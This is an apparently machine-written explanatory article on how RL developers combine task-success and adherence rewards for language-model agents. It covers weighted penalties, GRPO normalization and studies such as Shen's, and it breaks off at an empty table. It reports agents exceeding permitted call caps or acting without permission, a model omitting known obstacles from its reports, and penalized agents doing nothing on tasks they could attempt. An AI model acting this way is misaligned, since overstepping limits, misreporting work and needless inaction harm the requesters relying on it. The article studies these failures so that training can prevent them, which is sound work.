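# Combining intent adherence and task success in one reinforcement learning objective

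## The two signals and the single number that training needs

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response, a grader scores it with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded responses more likely. Companies that build large language models use it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They also use it to train agents, which are models that work through a job in many steps, editing files, calling software tools and sending requests to outside services. The simplest reward for an agent is based on the outcome, such as whether the tests pass or the answer is right.

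People who delegate a task tend to say how they want it done and set limits, such as a budget or a folder to leave alone. Alongside the reward for task success, a second reward can score how well the agent followed these instructions and limits. The two scores often diverge, so a developer who trains on both has to decide how to combine them. The main options are a weighted sum, a gate that rewards one only if the agent also achieves the other, and constrained optimization, which maximizes success subject to a minimum rate of adherence.

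In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when there is friction in a task. The training reward is one of the places where a developer sets that trade-off.

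### What each signal measures

A task-success reward scores only the result of a run. An adherence reward scores whether the run followed the requester's instructions and stayed within their limits, whatever the result.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in date-handling code without touching the database schema file. The grader for task success runs a test suite on the repaired code and gives 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. For adherence, a short program compares the repository before and after and gives 1 if the schema file has not changed and 0 otherwise. An agent that fixes the bug by editing the schema gets 1 for success and 0 for adherence. If the agent finds no way to fix the bug without editing the schema, and stops and reports this, it gets 0 for success and 1 for adherence.

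In their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) single out mathematics and programming as fields with a stronger training signal than human opinion, because a program can match an answer against the known one or run the tests. Office work allows fewer such checks. Suppose a manager asks an agent to arrange a staff lunch for twelve, spend at most 300 euros, email nobody outside the company without asking first, and keep the invitation formal. A program can confirm that the order and the calendar entry exist, which settles task success. It can also read the order total and the email log. But whether the invitation is formal is a matter of judgement, usually left to a judge model, which is a second language model with instructions for scoring.

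Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, a paper on training models to follow instructions with many constraints, use this mixture. Rules in code check things like length and format, and a judge model checks things like style and coherence. Each constraint *i* gets a mark *m* of 1 or 0, and there are two obvious ways to turn *n* marks into one adherence score:

$$R_{\text{all}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} m_i \qquad\qquad R_{\text{share}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

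The first pays only for a response that meets every constraint. The second pays the share of constraints met.

The all-or-nothing score is sparse, because a model that meets each of five constraints 70% of the time, independently, earns a reward on only about 17% of its attempts and has little to learn from on the rest. The share of constraints met is denser but ambiguous. In the lunch example, an agent that spends 500 euros and one that writes a chatty invitation both meet two constraints out of three, so both score 0.67. Zhang and colleagues warn that treating the response with the higher average as better can teach a model to neglect particular constraints. They keep the strict score and reduce the sparsity by reusing failures. For each instruction, their method samples six responses and picks two failures. It deletes the constraints those failures missed from the instruction, then trains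 on them as successes under the shortened instruction. The same text therefore scores 1 under one instruction and 0 under another, which should push the model to attend to what the instruction contains. This contrast matters a good deal for a spending cap, because a run that overspent now counts as a success whenever the instruction names no cap.

For agents, an adherence check also has to cover the whole run, because the final state can fail to show a breach. If an agent deletes a protected file and later restores it, the deletion appears in the log of its actions but not in the repository.

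### Why the update takes one number

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses some form of policy gradient. The policy, written π, is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses *y* to a prompt *x*. The update has this shape:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The second factor is the direction in the model's parameter space that makes response *y* more likely. The first factor, *c*, is a number. The update moves in that direction if *c* is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and the size of *c* sets how far it moves. Wang and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning fits the same template, with *c* equal to 1 for every token (the unit of text a model reads and writes), and that the methods differ largely in how they compute *c*.

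When the reward depends only on the outcome, it arrives at the last step. Without discounting, every earlier token gets the same total reward. If an agent makes forty tool calls, each gets the same credit, including any that broke a limit. Finer-grained rewards exist, but they still give each token a single number.

A pair of scores such as "1 for success, 0 for adherence" cannot enter the update as a pair. If a developer instead computes one update from success, with coefficient *c*₁, and another from adherence, with coefficient *c*₂, both coefficients multiply the same direction. Applying both updates is therefore the same as applying a single update with coefficient *c*₁ + *c*₂. The result is still a weighted sum, with weights that depend on whatever scales the two scores happened to have.

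Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Wang and colleagues credit to Shao and colleagues (2024) and which powered the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, computes *c* by comparison. The algorithm samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and gives response *i* the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where *r̄* is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean makes the score relative: a response gains probability only if it did better than its siblings. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. (Implementations add a tiny constant to σ so that the division still works.)

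### Four outcomes, two of them in dispute

Each run gets one yes-or-no score for finishing and one for keeping the limit, so it can end in four ways. The table shows the GRPO advantages for a group of four responses, one of each kind, when training uses only one of the two signals. With either signal, the rewards are two ones and two zeros, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 and each advantage is plus or minus one.

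| Outcome | Finished | Limit kept | Advantage, success only | Advantage, adherence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | yes | yes | +1 | +1 |
| Overstep | yes | no | +1 | −1 |
| Shortfall | no | yes | −1 | +1 |
| Double failure | no | no | −1 | −1 |

A model trained on success alone gets the same reward for an overstep as for a safe completion, and one trained on adherence alone gets the same reward for a shortfall as for a safe completion. A combined reward has to break these ties. Every sensible method ranks the safe completion highest and the double failure lowest, though some score either the overstep or the shortfall just as low. The methods differ in how they rank the overstep against the shortfall and in how far above both they score the safe completion.

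The shortfall row also groups together runs that a requester would judge very differently. An agent that worked hard, hit the limit and reported back gets the same two binary scores as an agent that did nothing.

Reports on GPT-6.1 Astra describe a similar shift. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays the original Wall Street Journal story, describes a model that had become better at finishing complex tasks and worse at staying within users' limits. It could carry on without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to external tools when that could be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, mentions greater persistence in completing tasks, which a success reward encourages. In the table's terms, this looks like fewer shortfalls and more oversteps. OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause of the regression, so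 the case does not show that the training reward was at fault.

In its safety overview of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists changes to its grading during reinforcement learning among the model's alignment improvements, and calls the model stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model, came out in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card, which found the new model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Neither signal in the table covers these omissions, which can corrupt both signals if the grader relies on the agent's own report.

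### An agent with ten calls

We can compare the methods on one invented example. An agent handles jobs that need information from a paid outside service, and the requester allows ten calls to that service per job. Some jobs are easy and some are hard. If the agent stays within the limit, it finishes 50% of the easy jobs and 5% of the hard ones. If it exceeds the limit, it finishes 90% of each kind. It can also do nothing, which keeps it within the limit but never finishes a job.

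| Job | What the agent does | Safe completion | Overstep | Shortfall | Double failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | stays inside the cap | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Hard | stays inside the cap | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Either | exceeds the cap | 0% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Either | does nothing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

An honest attempt to stay within the cap still exceeds it by accident 10% of the time. The table omits these accidental breaches, as does any calculation that doesn't mention them. They matter mainly when a reward penalizes breaches so heavily that not trying becomes the safer choice.

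If the reward is task success alone, exceeding the cap earns an average of 0.9 per job, while an honest attempt earns 0.5 on an easy job and 0.05 on a hard one. Training on this reward can therefore increase violations even though it doesn't reward them directly. If the reward is adherence alone, an honest attempt and doing nothing both earn 1, so the reward doesn't favor the attempt.

GRPO makes the first of these problems worse on the hard jobs. If all four runs in a group respect the cap, the chance that none of them finishes is 0.95⁴, about 81%. Every success reward in those groups is 0, so the model learns nothing from them. If one of the four runs exceeds the cap, there is about a 77% chance (0.9 × 0.95³) that it will be the only one to finish. The rewards are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The run that broke the cap gets an advantage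 of +1.73, and each of the three that respected it gets −0.58.

Using the adherence reward instead flips the signs, so the breach gets −1.73 and each of the other three gets +0.58. Those three would get the same +0.58 if they had done nothing.

### Limits and preferences

Some of a requester's conditions must hold in every run, while others can be traded against task success. Suppose the ten calls come out of a quota that a whole department shares, and the eleventh blocks somebody else's work. The cap is then a limit, because finishing the job does not make up for exceeding it. Runs that exceed it are ruled out, and the remaining runs are ranked by success. Suppose instead that ten was a rough guess at how many calls the job should take, and the requester would gladly accept two more to see it done. Then the cap is a preference, and a given gain in success is worth a certain number of extra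 calls.

The wording of a request does not always show whether it sets a limit or a preference. "At most ten calls" sounds like a limit and "try to keep it under ten" like a preference, but people use both loosely, so a developer who writes thousands of training prompts has to decide which is meant and label each one. The research terms can mislead here, because Zhang and colleagues call a constraint "hard" when code can verify it and "soft" when verifying it needs a judge model. By their definition, a formatting rule is hard even if nobody minds an occasional lapse, and a ban on disclosing confidential plans may be soft although no lapse is acceptable.

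Whether an instruction is a preference or a limit changes what counts as a good result. A model that keeps to ten calls in 95 runs out of 100 does well if ten is a preference, but if ten is a limit, it has broken it five times. The distinction also changes how to score a breach. A yes-or-no score gives eleven calls and forty calls the same 0, so once a run has gone over, the adherence reward no longer favours stopping. A score that falls with each extra call fixes this, but it gives a small reward to runs that are only slightly over, which suits a preference better than a limit.

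Training alone cannot guarantee that an agent stays within a limit, because it shifts probabilities and a typical language model gives every possible continuation some probability above zero. Enforcing the limit in a program is more dependable where possible, for instance by having the service refuse calls beyond a set number. Many limits cannot be enforced this way. Whether an agent should have asked before using a particular service often depends on what the user meant, which no filter can determine from the request in advance, so these cases depend more on the model's trained behaviour.

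In the running example, the ten-call cap is a limit. Any fixed penalty for an eleventh call treats that limit as a preference, because it weighs the violation against the reward from the extra call. This is safe only while the penalty is larger than any reward the extra call can add.

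## Adding a weighted adherence term to the task reward

The simplest way to combine the two signals is to add them. Let $R_{\text{task}}$ be the task-success reward of a run and $R_{\text{adh}}$ its adherence reward. The developer picks a fixed positive weight $w$ before training, and each run earns

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + w\,R_{\text{adh}}$$

A second weight on the task reward is unnecessary, because only the ratio between the two weights affects how runs rank against each other.

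A developer can also subtract a penalty for violations instead of adding a bonus for adherence. Let $B$ be 1 if the run broke a limit and 0 if it did not, so that $R_{\text{adh}} = 1 - B$. Then

$$R_{\text{task}} + w(1-B) = (R_{\text{task}} - wB) + w$$

The bonus version gives every run $w$ more reward than the penalty version. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so this constant cancels and the updates are identical. With a weight of 0.5, the bonus version gives 1.5 for a safe completion, 1 for an overstep, 0.5 for a shortfall and 0 for a double failure. The penalty version gives 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. In a group with one run of each kind, the distances from the mean are +0.75, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.75 in both versions. The overstep earns more than the shortfall when the weight is below 1, and less when it is above 1.

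This equivalence holds only if every run receives the term exactly once. If the grader adds it at each step, a bonus favors long runs and a penalty favors runs that end early. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a robotics paper, describes a harmful case in a type of training where breaking a constraint raises the probability that the episode ends. This shrinks the task reward the robot can expect, but it shrinks the penalties by the same factor, so a robot that breaks the constraint is also penalized less for, say, using too much power in its joints. The paper fixes this by writing every term as a non-negative reward. For a language model agent, scoring adherence once over the complete log of the run avoids the problem.

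### The break-even weight

Suppose the highest task reward an agent can earn on a job is $V_c$ if it keeps the limit and $V_v$ if it breaks it. After the penalty, the best violating run earns $V_v - w$, while the best compliant run still earns $V_c$. Compliance pays more only if

$$w > V_v - V_c$$

The right-hand side is the break-even weight. Suppose the reward is the share of a batch of work that the agent finishes, and the agent can finish 70% with ten calls or all of it with seventeen. The break-even weight is then 0.3. With a penalty of 0.2, the violating seventeen-call run scores 0.8, still more than the 0.7 for the ten-call run. With a penalty of 0.4, it scores only 0.6.

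If the task reward always lies between 0 and 1, the gap can never exceed 1, so any weight above 1 exceeds the break-even point on every job. A large weight isn't automatically the right choice, though, because an agent chooses a way of working, not a finished run, and even a careful way of working sometimes breaks a limit by accident.

### The ten-call agent with accidental slips

The ten-call agent can exceed the cap, make an honest attempt or do nothing. Exceeding the cap always incurs the penalty, and an honest attempt incurs it in the 10% of runs that go over by accident. (Assume that a slip doesn't change the chance of finishing.) The expected reward is the success rate minus the expected penalty:

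| What the agent does | Easy job | Hard job |
|---|---|---|
| exceeds the cap | 0.9 − *w* | 0.9 − *w* |
| makes an honest attempt | 0.5 − 0.1*w* | 0.05 − 0.1*w* |
| does nothing | 0 | 0 |

On an easy job, the honest attempt beats exceeding the cap when 0.5 − 0.1*w* > 0.9 − *w*, so *w* must be above about 0.44. Without slips the threshold would be 0.4, but slips make honest attempts incur part of the penalty too. The honest attempt beats doing nothing when 0.5 − 0.1*w* > 0, so *w* must be below 5. Any weight between about 0.44 and 5 therefore makes the honest attempt the best choice.

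On a hard job, the honest attempt beats exceeding the cap only if the weight is above about 0.94, and it beats doing nothing only if the weight is below 0.5, so no weight makes it the best choice. When the weight rises past 0.9, the agent's best choice switches from exceeding the cap to doing nothing. The next table gives the best choice at each weight and the overall results if half the jobs are easy and half are hard.

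| Weight | Best on easy jobs | Best on hard jobs | Jobs finished | Jobs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.44 | exceed the cap | exceed the cap | 90% | 100% |
| 0.44 to 0.9 | honest attempt | exceed the cap | 70% | 55% |
| 0.9 to 5 | honest attempt | do nothing | 25% | 5% |
| above 5 | do nothing | do nothing | 0% | 0% |

An agent that made an honest attempt at every job would finish 27.5% of them and go over the cap on 10%. No weight in the table produces that agent, so no single weight suits both kinds of job. A separate weight for each kind wouldn't help either, because no weight works for the hard jobs.

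We can work out when a workable weight exists. Let $s$ be the success rate of an honest attempt, $e$ the success rate of a run that exceeds the cap, and $p$ the rate of accidental slips. An honest attempt is the best choice when

$$\frac{e-s}{1-p} < w < \frac{s}{p}$$

and this range is empty unless $s > p\,e$. For the hard jobs, $s$ is 0.05 and $p\,e$ is 0.09. If the agent slipped only 5% of the time, $p\,e$ would fall to 0.045 and a narrow range would open, from about 0.89 to 1. At 2% it would run from about 0.87 to 2.5. A developer may therefore gain more from reducing slips, for instance by showing the agent a running count of its calls, than from searching for a better weight.

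If the cap is strict, doing nothing may be the right response to a hard job, since an honest attempt breaks the cap twice as often as it finishes the job. The developer still has a problem, because the model has to judge for itself which jobs are hard, and it gets the same reward for skipping a job it could have finished as for skipping a hopeless one.

Li and Shi (2026) call this outcome the inaction trap in *RLVP*. They trained a model to prove theorems with a penalty for each faulty proof step and no reward for finishing, which is the limiting case of a very large weight. Success fell to roughly zero in all three training runs, since a model that attempts nothing makes no faulty steps. In simulated airline customer service, they penalized the model for breaking general procedural rules that had little to do with whether the customer's request succeeded. The model soon stopped making the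 calls that could break a rule.

Their remedy is to keep the outcome reward as the main incentive, penalize only specific bad actions that a program can detect, and give a small reward for the compliant alternative. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent performs through shell commands, this cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. The agent also issued about three times as many productive commands, so it had not become passive. Its success rate was 9.7%, against 12.2% with the outcome reward alone, a difference within the noise. Both rates are so low that they are weak evidence of how the method affects success on tasks the model can usually do.

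### A fixed penalty on tasks where violations pay more

Shen (2026) tested the break-even idea in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* on tasks much like the ten-call example. In one family of tasks, an agent completes jobs using local computation and requests to an outside service, with a cap on total requests. The task reward rises with the value of the completed jobs, so extra requests earn more reward by completing more real work.

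Before training, a program checks every task by running two reference solutions. One reaches the minimum goal within the cap, and the other breaks the cap and earns more than any compliant run could. Each task can therefore be completed within the cap, but has a break-even weight above zero. Many tasks also have an authorized twin, with the same jobs and scoring but a higher cap that allows the same extra requests.

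Shen used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters. One was trained on the task reward alone, and the other on the task reward minus 1 for any run that broke a limit, even if the agent later repaired the breach. The task instructions stated the limit in both cases. Shen's reported task scores lie between 0 and 1, so a penalty weight of 1 is at or above every possible break-even point. Each model then made 48 attempts per condition, two on each of 24 tasks.

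| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the restricted cap | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke it and beat the best compliant reward | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Safe completion, restricted cap | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Average work done, restricted cap | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Average work done, authorized twin | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Finished all the work, authorized twin | 62.5% | 97.9% | 89.6% |

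Training on the task reward alone nearly tripled the violation rate, even though the instructions stated the cap. With the penalty, the rate fell to less than a third of its starting value. All three models reached the minimum goal in every restricted attempt, so the safe completion rate here is 100% minus the violation rate.

With the restricted cap, the model trained with the penalty did 0.689 units of work, and the model trained without it did 0.908. Much of the extra work came from requests that the agent had no permission to make. The requester had already given up that work by setting the cap, so it should not count as a loss from adherence.

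The authorized twins give a better measure of lost legitimate work, because there the agent may use the extra requests. Average work fell from 0.999 to 0.965, a loss of about 3%, and the model finished all the work in 43 of 48 attempts, down from 47. This loss reflects excess caution when the extra requests are allowed. An agent can also be too cautious under a tight cap, for example by stopping after seven calls when it is allowed ten. Detecting that would require comparing its work with the most it could do within the cap.

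Shen also varied the share of training tasks on which breaking the cap earned more reward, using the task reward alone. The remaining tasks were authorized versions, where the agent could do all the extra work without a violation. After the same amount of training, the rate of profitable violations (those that earned more than any compliant run could) was 18.8% when a quarter of the tasks had this conflict and 81.3% when all of them did. The mixture seemed to protect the model only temporarily. When training on the 25% mixture continued to 128 updates, the model committed profitable violations in 97.9% of its attempts. This should worry developers who assume that a few badly scored tasks will have little effect in a large training set.

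The penalty worked less well on a model that had already learned to break the cap. Shen took a model trained on the task reward alone and continued its training with and without the penalty. It broke the cap in 34 of 48 attempts with the penalty and 44 of 48 without it. This is probably partly because GRPO compares runs within a group. If 90% of runs break the cap, about 43% of groups of eight contain no compliant run. Every run in such a group gets the same penalty, so subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it.

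What the model learned from the penalty carried over to new tasks, though with less effect as the tasks became more different:

- On new tasks of the same kind, with different caps and wordings, profitable violations occurred in 1 of 288 restricted attempts, against 135 for the model trained on the task reward alone.
- Some new tasks replaced the overall cap with a separate one for each account, a rule absent from training. The model trained with the penalty broke a limit in 15 of 96 attempts, against 78.
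- In 32 release tasks, the owner changed the requirements for evidence and approval partway through. The safe completion rate was 89.1% with the penalty and 53.1% without it, and both models did all the real work.
- When these changes came together with the withdrawal and return of permission to use an outside vendor, the rates were 56.3% and 45.3%.

In one transfer test, the penalty only offset the increase in violations from task-only training. Two models trained only on software repair were tested on a resource allocation task. The one trained with the penalty broke limits in 39 of 62 restricted attempts, the same number as the untrained model, while the one trained on the task reward alone broke them in 46.

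These results come from a single author and a four-billion-parameter model, and a program could detect every violation exactly, which isn't possible for instructions about tone or style. Each condition had only one trained model, so the 48 attempts show how results vary between tasks, but a second training run might have given different results. The study also tested only one penalty weight, so it doesn't show how wide the workable range is. Because every model always reached the minimum goal under the cap, the tasks resemble the easy jobs in the ten-call example. Doing nothing was never the better choice, so the experiment couldn't lead models to learn to do nothing, as the hard jobs would.

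### A graded bonus for responding to constraints

The adherence term does not have to be a yes-or-no check. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, use a graded bonus that requires no checker for individual constraints:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{task}}(x,y) + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x_{\setminus C})\big]$$

Here *x* is the full request, *y* is the model's plan, and $x_{\setminus C}$ is the request with its constraints deleted. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The weight α corresponds to *w*. After the model writes a plan for the full request, the training program runs the model again on the shortened request and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the same plan in each case. If deleting "budget of 4,300 dollars" barely changes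 them, the model was hardly using the budget, and the bonus is small.

Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three planning benchmarks, both with the task reward alone and with the adherence bonus added at α = 0.001. In BlocksWorld, the model must find a legal sequence of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. In TravelPlanner, it must plan an itinerary that fits a traveler's budget and preferences. T-Eval tests planning with software tools.

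| Benchmark (score in %) | Before training | Task reward only | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld, accuracy | 31.2 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| TravelPlanner, plans meeting every constraint | 2.2 | 45.0 | 56.1 |
| T-Eval, F1 score | 84.2 | 87.3 | 88.1 |

The largest gain was on TravelPlanner, where the constraints change from one request to the next. The bonus also gave the model something to learn from when every attempt failed. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, never earned the task reward on BlocksWorld during training, so it learned nothing from that reward, but it improved with the bonus. The extra pass through the model added about 10% to the training time.

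The bonus measures whether the constraints influence the plan, not whether the plan satisfies them. A plan that spends far more than the budget because the request mentioned one would also differ from the plan for the shortened request. The task reward prevents this because in these benchmarks it already requires a valid plan. Breaking a constraint therefore never earns the model more task reward, whereas in Shen's experiments it did. CARL is good evidence that a graded term can help a model learn to meet many requirements at once, but weak evidence about how to trade success against a limit.

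Its results do show how sensitive training can be to the weight. On BlocksWorld, accuracy was 73.8% without the bonus and 77.2% at α = 0.001, and peaked at 0.002. It was still 75.6% at 0.005, but at 0.01 it fell far below the score without the bonus. A developer who tried only values up to 0.005 would conclude that the weight hardly matters.

One reason for the collapse is that the divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep raising its reward by making its plans depend more on the constraint text, whether or not the plans get better. To limit this, Qi and colleagues rely on a separate penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. When they replaced the divergence with a squared difference, training collapsed after about 120 steps, and accuracy ended at 0.2%.

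### Why a small change in weight can change the whole policy

The agent's behavior can change abruptly as the adherence weight *w* increases, even when the adherence term is bounded. The expected reward of any way of working is its success rate minus *w* times its violation rate, which is a straight line when plotted against *w*. The agent's best choice is the way of working with the highest line. That choice stays the same as *w* increases until another line crosses above it, and then the best choice switches entirely to the other way of working.

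In the ten-call example, exceeding the cap and doing nothing on a hard job earn the same average reward at a weight of 0.9. At 0.89, exceeding the cap earns 0.01 more on average, and at 0.91 it earns 0.01 less. Across an even mix of easy and hard jobs, raising the weight from 0.89 to 0.91 cuts the share of jobs finished from 70% to 25% and the share over the cap from 55% to 5%. Results in between are possible only at a weight of exactly 0.9, where the agent could make either choice.

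A real training run may stop before the model has fully switched, which hides some of the jump. GRPO has the opposite effect because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If two runs in a group earn 0.71 and the other two earn 0.70, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for rewards of 1 and 0, so even a tiny difference can produce a full-sized update. Normalization also changes the weights themselves.

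Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties, give a simple mathematical case. The problem is to make cos *x* as small as possible for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The answer is the point where sin *x* equals ε. With a fixed penalty, the objective becomes

$$\min_{x}\; \cos x + c\,\sin x$$

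For any *c* below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin *x* is 1 and breaks the constraint. For any *c* above 1, the minimum is at 0, which more than satisfies the constraint but maximizes cos *x*. At *c* = 1 the two ends tie, so no value of *c* gives the right answer. This happens because the trade-off curve between cos *x* and sin *x* is concave, and minimizing a weighted sum can only find points on the curve's convex envelope. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning with several objectives, where a weighted sum can miss policies that no other policy beats on every objective if policies must be deterministic.

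No weight selects an honest attempt at a hard job, even though it breaks the cap less often than deliberately exceeding it and finishes more jobs than doing nothing. An agent that deliberately exceeds the cap on one hard job in ten and does nothing on the rest finishes 9% of them and breaks the cap on 10%. An agent that honestly attempts every hard job also breaks the cap on 10% but finishes only 5%. The reward subtracts the same amount for deliberate and accidental breaches, so it scores the first agent higher.

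Ramirez and colleagues also show how hard it is to hit a target with a fixed weight. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. Of the weights that met the target, the one that came closest to it gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for a method that adjusted its weight during training. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked. But each weight tried requires a full training run, and in another experiment, where they shrank a neural network to half its size, they needed seven runs to find an acceptable weight. A weight tuned for one task may also fail on the next, because its effect depends on the scale of the other terms.

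They accept fixed penalties for preferences but not for requirements. A developer who lowers the weight from 1 to 0.8 appears to be tuning a setting, but in the ten-call example the change makes the agent break the cap on every hard job. In constrained optimization, the developer sets the required adherence rate, and the weight adjusts during training to meet it.

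## How reward normalization changes the weights

Because GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, the weight a developer gives a term in the reward formula doesn't show how strongly that term drives the update. Several recent methods normalize each term separately before adding them. This evens out the terms' influence, but it can weaken a penalty that the developer set high enough to enforce a limit.

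### The effective weight

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of terms $r_k$ with declared weights $w_k$, so that $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$. For response *i*, let $z_{ik}$ be the standardized score on term *k*, meaning the number of standard deviations by which the response lies above the group's mean on that term:

$$z_{ik} = \frac{r_{ik} - \bar r_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The distance from the mean is then $\sigma_k z_{ik}$. Substituting this into the GRPO advantage gives

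$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R} = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,(r_{ik} - \bar r_k)}{\sigma_R} = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\; z_{ik}$$

The fraction in front of $z_{ik}$ is the effective weight of term *k*, which is its declared weight times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the sum. Since $\sigma_R$ is the same for every term, the ratio between two effective weights depends only on the products $w_k\sigma_k$. In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for an unweighted sum, where the implicit weights are the standard deviations of the terms.

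A term can have a large standard deviation because its scale is wide or because responses differ a lot on it. A yes-or-no score has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the responses pass, 0.3 when 90% do and about 0.1 when 99% do. The effective weight of an adherence term therefore tends to shrink as the model learns to stay within the limit, even though the declared weight stays the same.

The denominator also depends on how the terms vary together. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) writes the variance of the sum as the total of all the terms' variances and covariances. When finishing the job tends to go with breaking the limit, the covariance is negative, $\sigma_R$ shrinks, and both effective weights grow. A single wide-ranging term can also dominate the total. In the paper's three-term example, one term's variance makes up about 91% of it.

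### A group of eight

Suppose eight runs attempt the same job. One finishes it, and four keep the limit. Both scores are yes-or-no, and both declared weights are 1. The standard deviations are

$$\sigma_{\text{task}} = \sqrt{\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac78} \approx 0.33 \qquad\qquad \sigma_{\text{adh}} = \sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12} = 0.5$$

Adherence therefore has about 1.5 times the effective weight of success. If the run that finished also kept to the limit, the effective weights are 0.72 for adherence and 0.48 for success. If it broke the limit, they are 1.03 and 0.68.

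Under GRPO, keeping the limit and finishing the task each add 1 to the reward, so a run that finishes but oversteps the limit gets the same reward as one that keeps the limit but doesn't finish, as the declared weights imply. Adherence still has more influence on the group's update because it separates four runs from the other four, while success separates one run from seven.

GRPO keeps the declared trade-off between breaches and success, meaning how much success it takes to make up for a breach. The break-even weight describes this trade-off, so it still holds under GRPO. The trade-off is easy to confuse with a term's influence, meaning how much of the difference between advantages comes from that term, which GRPO lets drift.

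### What summing first erases

Normalizing the sum also hides how much better one response is than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show this with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, so that each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same. (Liu and colleagues divide by *n* − 1 when they compute the standard deviation. Dividing by *n* would give −1 and +1 in both cases.)

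If the two rewards are success and adherence, a pair of runs with totals of 0 and 2 contains a double failure and a safe completion, while a pair with totals of 0 and 1 contains a double failure and either an overstep or a shortfall. Normalization preserves the correct ranking within each pair. But a batch contains groups from many prompts, and after normalization a group with a safe completion moves the model no further than a group whose best run earned only one of the two rewards.

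One possible fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages then become ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1, and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2. However, Liu and colleagues found that this change added only a few distinct sets of advantages once groups had more responses or more rewards.

### GDPO: normalize each term first

Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), changes the order of operations:

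1. For each term separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation. This gives the standardized scores $z_{ik}$.
2. Multiply each standardized score by its declared weight and add them up: $u_i = \sum_k w_k z_{ik}$.
3. Subtract the mean of all the sums in the batch and divide by their standard deviation, so that advantages don't grow as the developer adds terms.

In the two-response example, a safe completion paired with a double failure now gets +1.41, and a shortfall paired with a double failure still gets +0.71. The third step rescales both numbers equally. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

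GDPO can't break every tie. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two responses earn only the first reward and one earns only the second, so all three total 1. They write that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages, but at equal weights the advantages are zero, because each response's standardized score on one reward is the exact opposite of its score on the other. If the rewards are success and adherence, the first two responses are oversteps and the third is a shortfall. Under either method, the model learns nothing from a group containing only these two outcomes unless the developer chooses unequal weights.

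Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must choose the right software functions and fill in their arguments. The correctness reward, which measured task success, ranged from −3 to 3. The format reward, which measured adherence, was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise, so its range was one-sixth as wide. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per question. The table gives average accuracy and correct format on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-calling benchmark, as means over five training runs.

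| Method | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B format | 3B accuracy | 3B format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
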